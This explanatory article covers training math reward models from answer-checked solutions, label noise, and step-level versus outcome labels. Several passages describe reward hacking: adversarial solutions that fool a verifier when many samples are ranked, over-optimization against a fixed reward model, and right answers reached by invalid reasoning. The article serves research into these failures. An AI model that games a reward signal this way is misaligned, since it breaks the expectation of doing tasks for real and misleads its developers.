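# Training reward models on right and wrong math solutions: how clean the signal is and what noise does to it

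## How right and wrong solutions become a reward model

A reward model is trained to score text, and developers use its scores to rank, select or guide a language model's outputs. For most tasks, the training signal comes from people who read two outputs and pick the better one. But school and competition math problems usually come with a reference answer, so a program can sort a language model's solutions into right and wrong without a human reader. A developer can then treat each right solution as preferred to each wrong one.

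Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI developed an early form of the approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained models to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Three years later, Alibaba's Qwen team trained a reward model on about 618,000 problems in English and Chinese (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*). Both teams labeled solutions by checking their final answers.

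### From one word problem to preference pairs

One GSM8K problem concerns a kennel with three German Shepherds and two Bulldogs. Each Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each Bulldog eats 3, and the question is how much food the dogs need in a week. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, which makes 21 a day and 147 a week, the reference answer in the dataset. Cobbe and colleagues print four attempts by GPT-3 models of two sizes. Two use this method and get 147. Another adds 5 × 7 to 2 × 7 and gets 49, which counts only one Shepherd and gives each Bulldog 1 kilogram a day. The last calculates a week's food for only one dog of each breed and gets 56.

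In actual training, the attempts usually come from one model, and they have to differ or there is nothing to compare. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem, and they stopped training the generating model after two passes through the data because its solutions became less varied after that. Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, sampled 100 per question from an equally early checkpoint for the same reason. Yang and colleagues sampled six per question.

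An answer checker, which can be a program or a model, then extracts each attempt's final answer, compares it with the reference, and sorts the attempts. Every answer in GSM8K is an integer, and Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, checked answers by matching strings. Jie and colleagues, checking the output of programs written for the same problems, counted two numbers as equal when they differed by at most 0.001. The choice matters because a solution that ends in "147.0" when the reference is "147" passes the numerical test but fails the string match.

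The checker marks two of the four solutions to the kennel problem right and two wrong. If all four had been right or all four wrong, there would be no contrast between them, and Yang and colleagues discard such problems. This filter removes problems that are very easy or very hard for the generating model. To keep the data from being all too simple, they added responses from other versions and sizes of their model.

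What remains goes into preference pairs, each made of a right solution (chosen) and a wrong solution (rejected) to the same problem. If k of n solutions are right, there are k × (n − k) pairs. The kennel problem gives four. Six attempts give nine pairs when three are right but five when only one is. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each problem's loss by its number of pairs, so that an evenly split problem doesn't outweigh a lopsided one. Lambert gives another reason to group pairs by problem in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models after pretraining: comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated, and a reward model overfits if it trains on them as separate examples.

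### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The scorer is itself a language model. Yang and colleagues start from one already fine-tuned on worked solutions, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a small head that outputs a single number, r, for a problem and solution taken together. Training then needs a rule that turns two such numbers into a prediction about which solution wins. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams, supplies one:

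P(solution 1 beats solution 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the scorer gives to the labelled order:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If a half-trained scorer gives 1.2 to the solution that reached 147 and 0.2 to the one that reached 49, the difference is 1.0, the predicted probability is σ(1.0) = 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.693, and reversing the two scores would give 1.313. Training changes the scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 for the pair in the right order and 0.73 for the reversed pair. A wrong label can therefore cause a large update in the wrong direction. If the scorer already separates two solutions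 correctly by 3 points and the label is reversed, one minus the predicted probability is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the result. Because each pair comes from a single problem, the loss also doesn't set a common zero point across problems. A solution that scores 1.2 on the kennel question isn't necessarily more likely to be right than one that scores 0.8 on a question about trains.

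Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions about human annotators that lead to the formula: each response has a fixed underlying value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution across annotators. They also expect annotators to err more often when two responses are close in value. A rule-based answer checker fits none of these assumptions well. It doesn't represent a group of annotators with different biases, it always returns the same verdict on the same solution, and its errors may come from a decimal point rather than from two solutions being close in quality. The formula's probability is therefore hard to interpret literally. But Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities to choose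 among outputs. It only needs to rank them correctly, so any score that rises whenever true quality rises is enough. This argument also applies to mathematics, provided the labels rank the solutions correctly.

### Classifiers and step-by-step scorers

Cobbe and colleagues did not use pairs at all. Their verifier is a classifier: it reads one solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct, and training moves that probability towards 1 or 0 according to the label. With the standard cross-entropy loss, a right solution costs −log p and a wrong one −log(1 − p). (They used squared error themselves and found that the choice made a negligible difference.)

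If the two scores from before are a classifier's raw outputs, the right solution, at 1.2, has p = 0.77 and a loss of 0.26. The wrong solution, at 0.2, has p = 0.55 and a loss of 0.80, although it already ranks below the right one. A classifier has to place each solution on an absolute scale, whereas the pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. But a classifier can learn from problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, though Jie and colleagues dropped those anyway. Sun and colleagues show that a classifier's raw output, before the logistic function, can serve directly as a reward, and that both kinds of training are meant to produce the same ordering.

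Researchers differ on what counts as an outcome reward model. Lambert reserves the term for the classifier and notes that a Bradley-Terry model trained on right and wrong pairs is "technically not an ORM". Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, trained a Bradley-Terry model on 64 pairs per problem, selected with the help of reference answers, and call it outcome-based because it scores only complete solutions. The broader definition is more useful for questions about label noise, since a classifier and a pairwise model get their labels from the same answer check.

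A process reward model scores each step instead. Uesato and colleagues had human annotators mark the first major mistake in a solution, labelled every earlier step correct and everything from the mistake onwards incorrect, and trained on these labels. Annotation was so slow that they ended with 1,560 solutions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaces the annotators with sampling. A model completes a partial solution many times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label for the steps so far. These labels are noisy because they still depend on the final answer. If a question is too hard for the model, every completion fails even when the steps so far are correct. If the question is very easy, the model recovers from a wrong step, which is then labelled as if it were correct. To reduce this noise, the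 paper samples 32 solutions per question and drops every question whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect.

### Why learn a score when a checker exists

On training problems, the checker is fast and uses little compute, so reinforcement learning often doesn't need a reward model that imitates it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the checker's verdict directly as the language model's reward and trains no separate scorer. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), most open reasoning models are now based on this method.

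When a student types in a homework problem without its answer, a checker has nothing to compare a solution against, but a reward model can still score the solution because it takes only the problem and the proposed solution as input. In their training pipeline, Yang and colleagues kept solutions whose final answers matched the annotated ones, and for synthetic problems without definitive answers they used a vote weighted by reward scores. They also wanted the reward model to give a signal about the quality of the reasoning, beyond the final answer, although they labeled its training data using final answers alone.

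A learned scorer therefore has to predict the label that the checker assigned using the reference, but from the solution's text. It can use any feature of the text that correlated with that label in training, including features that have nothing to do with mathematics.

### Three meanings of "correct"

People call a solution correct when its answer matches the reference, when its answer is true, or when its reasoning is valid. To judge reasoning, Uesato and colleagues had their annotators count a step as a major mistake if it states something incorrect or if nobody could reach the correct solution from there without undoing it. The three meanings can coincide, but the table shows cases where they differ. It uses invented solutions to the kennel problem, the last of which extends the real attempt that reached 49. It assumes a crude checker that compares the last number in the text with "147"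 character by character.

| Solution | Matches the reference | Answer is true | Reasoning is valid | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15 + 6 = 21 kg a day, and 21 × 7 = 147" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right, with the right label |
| The same steps, ending in "147.0" | No | Yes | Yes | False negative |
| "3 dogs × 7 days = 21, and 21 × 7 = 147" | Yes | Yes | No | Flawed positive |
| "35 + 14 = 49 kg a week, or 147 kg every three weeks" | Yes | No | No | False positive |

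A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker labels right, and a false negative is a right answer that it labels wrong. A flawed positive is a solution that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. The example in the table counts the week twice and leaves out the Bulldogs, and no comparison of final answers could detect these errors.

Gupta and Joshi write the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

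ρ+ = P(checker accepts | answer is wrong)

ρ− = P(checker rejects | answer is right)

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantities ρ0 and ρ1. Flawed positives count towards ρ+ if the goal is valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out, but not if the goal is a right final answer. The same checker running on the same solutions therefore has a higher error rate when the goal is valid reasoning. Some of the disagreement over how clean these labels are is about which goal to measure against.

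The two error rates can mislead because ρ+ is a fraction of the wrong solutions and ρ− is a fraction of the right ones. Neither gives the fraction of accepted solutions that are wrong, which also depends on how hard the problem is. For illustration, a checker with ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.10 would accept 18 of 20 right attempts and 4 of 80 wrong ones on a hard problem, so nearly a fifth of the accepted solutions would be wrong. On an easy problem with 80 right attempts and 20 wrong ones, under 2 percent of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

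A right and a wrong solution are paired in reversed order only if the checker rejects the right one and accepts the wrong one. If errors are independent, the chance is ρ+ × ρ−, or half a percent with the same figures. More often, a single error produces a pair that should not exist, with two right solutions or two wrong ones. A bad reference answer is worse, because it causes both kinds of error on one problem. If 49 were stored as the answer to the kennel problem, the attempt that reached 49 would rank above both attempts that reached 147.

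It also matters whether errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call errors random when their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic when it also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. A checker that rejects "0.5" where the reference has "1/2" makes a systematic error, and every resulting pair favours fractions over decimals.

### What the score is for, and what is in dispute

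A trained reward model's score has several uses. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N solutions and returns the one with the highest score. In weighted voting, it adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In guided sampling, such as Faria and Smith's QAlign, it repeatedly rewrites part of a solution and keeps or discards each rewrite with a probability that depends on the change in score. Yang and colleagues also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

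Researchers and developers who agree on all of this can still disagree about how far to trust the label. One view is that a checked answer is a clean label because a mechanical comparison is more consistent than human raters, and a better checker could fix the few mistakes that remain. Another is that bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, so even a perfect checker would train the reward model to give high scores to some bad solutions. A third is that the labels contain errors of every kind, but these mostly average out over many thousands of pairs, and the errors to worry about are those that follow a pattern a model can learn.

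## The view that a checked answer is a clean label

One argument for using checked answers as labels is that human preference labels are noisy. When two people compare the same pair of summaries or pieces of advice, they pick the same one only about 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Suppose that one response really is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 60 percent agreement implies that each rater is wrong on about 28 percent of pairs, and 70 percent agreement implies about 18 percent. Some of this disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a response rather than from error, but the reward model gets contradictory labels either way.

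Whether a final answer matches the reference answer doesn't depend on the annotator's taste. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, a report on a family of math models from Nvidia, appeal to the "objective, consistent, verifiable nature" of mathematics. Checking answers also takes little work. Uesato and colleagues had human annotators label the steps of only 1,560 solutions, whereas Cobbe and colleagues labelled about 750,000 solutions by their final answers (100 attempts at each of 7,500 training problems) and Yang and colleagues about 3.7 million.

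A consistent checker can still be wrong, though. If its reference answer is wrong, it makes the same mistake on every solution, so this view also depends on the references being right. There is some evidence that they are for GSM8K. After workers had written the problems, Cobbe and colleagues had other workers solve all of them again, and repaired or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. In a second round on a smaller subset, answers still differed on 1.7 percent of problems. They estimate from this that 1.7 percent of the problems have serious errors or ambiguities, and allow that more may contain subtle ones. At that rate, about 130 of the 7,500 training problems would be faulty.

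The 1.7 percent figure isn't directly comparable to the 30 to 40 percent disagreement among raters of ordinary responses, because the second round came after the workers had already removed the disagreements they found in the first. But their ability to remove them supports this view. If two people get different totals for a week of dog food, they can redo the arithmetic and find the mistake, which people who prefer different summaries can't do. Someone does have to do this checking, though, and Cobbe and colleagues cite an estimate that around 30 percent of the data in MathQA, another set of word problems, has inconsistencies.

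### What the GSM8K verifier gained

The original experiment tested whether a model could learn anything useful from such labels. Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the worked solutions in GSM8K and used it to produce the 100 attempts per problem. They then trained a second model, the verifier, for one pass through the labelled attempts. Both models had the same number of parameters, except in tests of the effect of size. They also kept training the verifier to predict the next word of solutions, which improved its judgments.

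By default, the verifier outputs a probability after every token (a word or piece of a word). Every token has the label of the whole solution, so the verifier has to estimate from the start whether the attempt will succeed. This is harder and noisier than judging a finished solution, and training was slower at first. But this verifier ended up ahead of one that scored only complete solutions, which soon overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting at every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning, while predicting only at the end lets it memorize the correct final answer. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, brought the complete-solution verifier to a similar level.

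For the baseline, they fine-tuned a model for 20 passes through the training set and let it answer each test problem once. To test the verifier, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. They describe the gain as roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger.

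Generating 100 solutions with the 6-billion-parameter model takes about three and a half times as much computation as generating one of the same length with the 175-billion-parameter model, not counting the verifier's computation. But the extra samples can't explain the gain on their own, because picking one of the 100 at random would do no better than sampling once. The verifier's scores must have separated right answers from wrong ones on problems that weren't in its training data, and it learned to do this from final-answer labels.

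In the same experiments, the verifier gave no benefit over fine-tuning when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues believe that a verifier trained on few problems overfits to their correct answers before it learns what correct reasoning looks like in general. The labels were presumably just as accurate in the small sets as in the large one, so accurate labels alone weren't enough to make the verifier better than fine-tuning.

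They also varied the sizes of the two models separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and a verifier remained effective even when it was much smaller than the generator. They infer that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than check the solution thoroughly. One of their printed examples fits this reading. In the problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the solver must find Jeff's share. The solution that the smaller verifier ranked highest gives Brad 100 dollars and Jeff 400. Its multiplication is correct and its layout is tidy, but the two shares add up to 500 dollars.

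### More samples, then lower accuracy

The 6-billion-parameter system became more accurate as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, and less accurate beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They used 100 solutions per problem elsewhere because that number captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

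This decline comes from selecting solutions with a model trained to imitate the answer checker. The model makes some mistakes, and a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores above every right one. Selecting with the checker itself could not cause a decline, because it would succeed whenever at least one sample matched the reference answer, and drawing more samples can only make that more likely.

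Cobbe and colleagues reduced the problem by letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, instead of returning the top one. Three to five voters worked best with 100 samples, and about 30 worked best with 3,200, which is still less than 1 percent of the samples. Under voting, a wrong solution that scores very high has only one vote, so it wins only if others near the top share its answer.

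### Qwen2.5-Math-RM and larger training sets

Small training sets were a weakness, so the next step was to label more problems. The first math reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team, Qwen2-Math-RM, used 206,000 problems in English. For its successor, Qwen2.5-Math-RM, Yang and colleagues used 361,000 problems in English and 257,000 in Chinese, and included solutions in which the model runs Python code as part of its reasoning. The rest of the procedure matched the kennel example, with six responses per problem. Adding responses from other versions and sizes of the model also helped balance right and wrong responses.

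The "listwise" loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over a problem's right-wrong pairs. It takes less computation than treating each pair as a separate example. Three right and three wrong responses make nine pairs, so training on each pair separately means running the model on 18 responses. The listwise version scores the six responses once and reuses the scores in all nine comparisons.

The resulting reward model has 72 billion parameters, and using it to select solutions gave a gain similar to the one on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues list the Qwen team's own figures for seven sets of test problems, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 62.9 percent with a single answer and 68.9 percent when the reward model chose among eight. Selection helped the 72-billion-parameter version less, raising its average from 68.2 to 70.8 percent, and on one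 of the seven sets it lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 80.1 percent.

Another advantage of automatic labels is that developers can renew them. Yang and colleagues used their reward model to choose solutions for fine-tuning, and the resulting stronger model could then supply new solutions for training the next reward model. When the language model starts to make new kinds of mistakes, a checker can label them the same day, while collecting new judgments from human raters each round would take far longer.

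### AceMath-RM and the choice of negatives

Liu and colleagues kept the same basic label but addressed one of its errors. They accepted that checkers that use rules to compare expressions inevitably reject some right answers because of their format. These false negatives enter the training data as examples of bad solutions.

They sampled 56 responses to each of 350,000 problems, four from each of 14 language models. The models ranged from the early Llama 2 7B to models with around 70 billion parameters. They mixed models to cover many kinds of mistake and to keep the reward model from learning one generator's style. They then used the Qwen team's evaluation software to compare each final answer with a reference answer.

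Next, they used what they call score-sorted sampling. They ranked the right responses to each problem with Qwen2.5-Math-RM, and separately ranked the wrong ones. They then randomly drew six responses, balanced between the 14 highest-ranked right ones and the 14 lowest-ranked wrong ones. If Qwen2.5-Math-RM scores highly a good solution that the checker has rejected, that solution ranks near the top of the wrong responses and is left out of the sample.

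In an invented example, 36 of the 56 responses are right, and the checker rejects four of them for writing 0.5 instead of 1/2. It then labels 24 responses wrong, and drawing from the bottom 14 leaves out the top ten, which probably include the four mislabelled ones. If the problem is easy, so that 50 responses are right and the checker rejects five of them, it labels only 11 responses wrong, nearly half of them in error. The method then excludes none, because there are fewer than 14 to draw from. It therefore helps least on easy problems, where false negatives make up the largest share of the negatives.

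The method also discards wrong solutions that are convincing enough to get a high score from the older model, and a new reward model could learn a lot from these. Sampling by score still helped slightly overall, with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scoring 67.41, compared with 67.07 under random sampling.

Liu and colleagues completed the data with short, simple solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems and their own AceMath models' responses to 30,000 problems. The final set had 356,000 problems with six responses each. They then trained versions of the reward model that each differed from the main one in a single respect. The scores below are the percentages of test problems solved when the reward model picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven test sets.

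| Version of AceMath-RM | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Main version (listwise Bradley-Terry loss, score-sorted sampling) | 67.41 | 69.53 |
| Pairwise Bradley-Terry loss | 67.33 | not reported |
| Classification with cross-entropy loss | 66.93 | 68.66 |
| Regression with squared error | 66.79 | not reported |
| Random sampling of responses | 67.07 | not reported |
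| Training started from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct instead of AceMath-Instruct | 66.93 | 69.09 |

For comparison, majority voting among eight solutions scored 64.95, and a perfect selector would have scored 77.21.

The pairwise and listwise versions compute the same comparisons in different ways and, as expected, performed almost equally, but pairwise training took 3.7 times as long. Classification and regression did somewhat worse. One possible reason is that a classifier can reduce its loss by recognizing which problems are hard, which doesn't help it choose among several solutions to one problem. Recognizing hard problems doesn't reduce a Bradley-Terry loss, because the problem's difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Balancing right and wrong responses already limits how much a classifier can gain this way, so this effect may explain only part of the gap.

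All these differences are under one point. Liu and colleagues averaged each score over 100 random draws of the eight solutions. This removes chance variation from the draw but not from training, and a second training run might move a score by a few tenths. The advantages of Bradley-Terry over classification and of starting from AceMath-Instruct are more credible than the others because they appear at both model sizes. The gain from removing suspected false negatives fits the view that better checking will clean up the labels, but at a third of a point it's weak evidence that these errors were doing much harm.

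AceMath-RM also shows that a "checked answer" may not have been checked against a reliable answer key. The reference answers for its 350,000 problems came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues describe as weaker in mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. When GPT-4o-mini gets a problem wrong, its reference answer can cause both false negatives and false positives. Score-sorted sampling may remove some of these errors, but then the label also depends on an earlier reward model's scores. The comparison of answers is still mechanical and repeatable, but its inputs come from language models.

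When the 72-billion-parameter AceMath-RM selected among solutions from AceMath-7B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 72.6 percent with eight samples to 74.4 percent with 128. Accuracy didn't decline in this range, but with the GSM8K verifier it didn't decline until after 400 samples either.

### What "unhackable" refers to

A stronger version of the claim appears in *Process Reinforcement Through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. They reward a math solution with 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and say this follows recent work that adopts "exact match with ground truth as unhackable rewards". Hacking a reward means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

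The claim is about the checker. An exact-match rule has no learned parameters, so a language model can't discover some odd phrasing that earns the reward without a matching answer. The claim is true almost by definition when a matching answer is all the developer wants. If the developer also wants valid reasoning, a lucky guess counts as a hack, and Cui and colleagues warn in the same paper that rewarding only the outcome may encourage solutions with incorrect reasoning and correct answers.

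They make no such claim for a model trained on the checker's labels. On the contrary, they write that optimizing against a fixed reward model eventually leads to over-optimization or reward hacking, because the language model moves away from the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. PRIME is their remedy. Alongside the checker it uses a learned reward model, which scores a solution y as

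r(y) = β × log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the reward model, itself a language model, assigns to the solution y, π₀(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Each token therefore gets its own reward, although training uses only right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions.

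At every training step, the language model writes new solutions, the checker labels them, and the reward model trains on those labels before its scores are used. After 240 steps, the PRIME model averaged 41.0 percent on seven tests of mathematics and programming, against 36.9 percent for a model trained on the checker's labels alone. So a reward model trained on checked answers can be useful even to a developer who has the checker. But Cui and colleagues report that the constant updating is key to the method's success, and a developer who trains a reward model once and then uses it on problems without reference answers has no checker to correct it.

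### From clean labels to a sound reward model

The view that a reliable comparison of answers leads to a reliable reward model assumes that the labels are accurate, meaning that the reference answers are right and the checker recognizes equivalent answers in other forms. This is a reasonable assumption for GSM8K, which has integer answers and two rounds of human checking. For competition problems with answers in many forms, or with references written by another language model, label accuracy has to be measured and can't be inferred from the 1.7 percent figure.

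The view also depends on a model trained on final answers learning what makes a solution valid. Cobbe and colleagues knew that some of their positive examples reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and they show one case in which their largest verifier did better than its labels. It gave a low score to a solution with a faulty explanation, which had been labelled positive because its final answer was right. If most solutions with right answers are also valid, then valid reasoning is a good predictor of the label, and a model may learn to detect it even though nobody labelled it.

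However, they chose that example by hand, and the coarse heuristics they suspected would also predict the label. The accuracy figures can't show which of the two a reward model has learned, because all of them, from the GSM8K verifier's to AceMath-RM's, measure only whether the selected solution's final answer matches the reference. A reward model that always picked a flawed solution with the right answer would get a perfect score.

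## The view that a right answer does not make a right solution

Even a perfect answer checker would accept some bad solutions. *Beyond Correctness*, by Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), has a short formula for how many. Suppose that a language model reasons validly on a fraction α of its attempts at a problem, that valid reasoning always succeeds, and that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer with probability ε. The share of attempts that pass the check is then

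α + ε(1 − α) = (1 − ε)α + ε

The term ε(1 − α) represents the flawed positives. They make up about 2 percent of the accepted solutions on an easy problem with α = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, but 47 percent on a hard problem with α = 0.1 and the same ε. This is a reason to label steps instead of final answers when training a reward model to recognize valid reasoning.

One reply to this argument is that the right-hand form of the formula still rises with α, so better reasoning always earns more reward as long as ε stays fixed. Answer labels do harm when some kinds of invalid reasoning reach the right answer often enough for a model to learn them.

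### Reasoning errors on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both kinds of label on grade-school problems. They measured the share of 1,319 test problems on which each system gave a wrong final answer. They also had human annotators read 200 right-answer solutions from each system, and measured the share with at least one wrong step.

All the systems used the same 70-billion-parameter base model. One was trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Another was given only five of those solutions, in its prompt, and then trained for several rounds on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Each system generated 96 samples per test problem and chose among them by majority voting or with a reward model.

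| Language model | Selection by | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitates human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitates human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Trains on its own right answers | Majority voting | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Trains on its own right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
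| Trains on samples that an outcome reward model ranks highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Under majority voting, the two ways of training the language model led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the model trained on its own right answers made far more reasoning errors. In one problem, it had to count the children in a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls and a tenth as many nongendered children. It repeatedly wrote that there were 3 boys, then went back to 30 and reached the correct total of 123.

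The outcome reward model, however, removed many of these errors although it had learned only from final answers. With the model that imitates human solutions, it did almost as well as the process reward model (4.4 percent against 3.5). That difference is too small to mean much, because the first figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.3 percent and the second from 0.5 to 6.5, depending on whether one annotator or both had to mark an error. The two reward models were also not independent, since Uesato and colleagues had only 1,560 annotated solutions and started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's parameters.

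They also compared the outcome reward model's prediction at every step with two labels. It matched the human label for the step 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome label, the kind it was trained on, only 77 percent of the time. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if a solution starts well and fails later, its first step has the outcome label "incorrect", which nobody could predict from that step. But the result was similar on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only for flawed positives. Their explanation is that a model finds it easier to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

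This is good evidence for the view that answer labels are enough. The last row of the table weakens the objection that the outcome reward model might have learned what a valid step looks like from the human solutions its starting language model was trained on, because that system used no human solutions beyond the five in its prompt. Training on the samples that the reward model ranked highest led to fewer reasoning errors than training on every sample with a right answer, so the reward model was a better guide to reasoning than the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing, because they expect invalid steps to lead to a right answer less often in mathematics than in other domains, which means a small ε in the formula.

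### Label quality and label detail

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with many more step labels and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Human labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid spending labor on obvious mistakes, the team mostly showed labelers solutions with wrong answers that the latest process reward model had scored highly. Only about 14 percent of the labeled solutions end in a right answer.

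The largest process reward model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, solved 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model got 72.9 percent right, the outcome reward model 63.8 and majority voting 61.3.

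These results don't show why step labels won. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, and the outcome reward model had about ten times as many. The step labels were also more detailed, and they didn't count flawed positives as right. To separate these causes, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model took the place of the human labelers. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small language model and trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions:

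- **Answer check.** Each solution has one label, which depends on whether its final answer matches the reference.
- **Whole-solution verdict.** Each solution has one label, "right" only if the large model accepts every step. It rejects a step if it puts the chance of a negative label above 20 percent.
- **Step verdicts.** Each step has a label from the large model, up to the first one it rejects.

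Replacing the answer check with a verdict on the whole solution changes the quality of the label but not its detail, since each solution still gets one bit. Step verdicts use the same judge as the whole-solution verdict and add only the location of the first mistake, so they add no information when the solution is valid.

Step verdicts were clearly best at every training set size, and whole-solution verdicts were noticeably better than the answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute the whole-solution verdicts' advantage to flawed positives, which the large model can reject but the answer check accepts. They measured success by final answers, so if they are right, flawed positives make a reward model worse even for a developer who cares only about answers.

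Flawed positives may not explain the whole gain in this comparison, because the large model can also correct a checker's false negatives. Its verdicts may be easier for a small model to imitate, since they depend only on the problem and the solution and not on a hidden reference answer. The large model makes mistakes of its own. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdict the more relevant outcome label because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of flawed positives, but they leave the choice to the reader.

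The benefit of the extra detail in step labels has little to do with noise. On a hard problem where 95 percent of attempts fail, learning that another attempt failed provides only 0.07 bits of information (log₂ of 1/0.95). Learning which step contains the first mistake provides 3.3 bits if ten steps are equally likely to contain it. So at most part of the large advantage of step labels over answer checking is evidence that answer labels are noisy.

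It can also explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference. The trend in the smaller experiment suggests that a few step-labelled solutions are about as useful as many answer-labelled ones, and the GSM8K data had roughly those proportions.

### Human step labels contain errors too

Marking steps is harder than comparing two numbers. Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators and later removed the data of four who disagreed too often with the rest. After that, pairs of annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92 percent of training solutions.

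When annotators judged solutions with right answers, they agreed 87 percent of the time on whether there was any error. This is close to the earlier 92 percent, but most of these solutions were sound, so two annotators who rarely marked errors would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Annotators were therefore least consistent on right-answer solutions, where step labels are supposed to improve on the answer check. In one case, they marked a solution as flawed because of a blank line before the final answer.

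For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues accepted labelers who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions. They also gave labelers the correct final answer, but not a worked solution. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, is credited with an estimate that about 20 percent of the dataset's step labels are wrong, but the estimate is unconfirmed. If it is correct, these labels are much noisier than the answer labels on GSM8K, although judging a step is also harder than judging a final answer.

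### Step labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled steps by sampling instead of using human labelers. A second language model, the completer, writes N continuations from each step. A step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

In the kennel problem, suppose a solution begins: "The three Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day. The two Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 5 kg a day." The second step is wrong. The completer writes eight continuations from it. Five add 15 and 5 and end at 140 kg a week. The other three recalculate the Bulldogs' share as 6 kg and reach 147. The wrong step therefore gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a correct step. On a harder problem, a correct step from which the completer succeeds three times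 out of eight would get the same two labels, so no threshold can separate the two steps.

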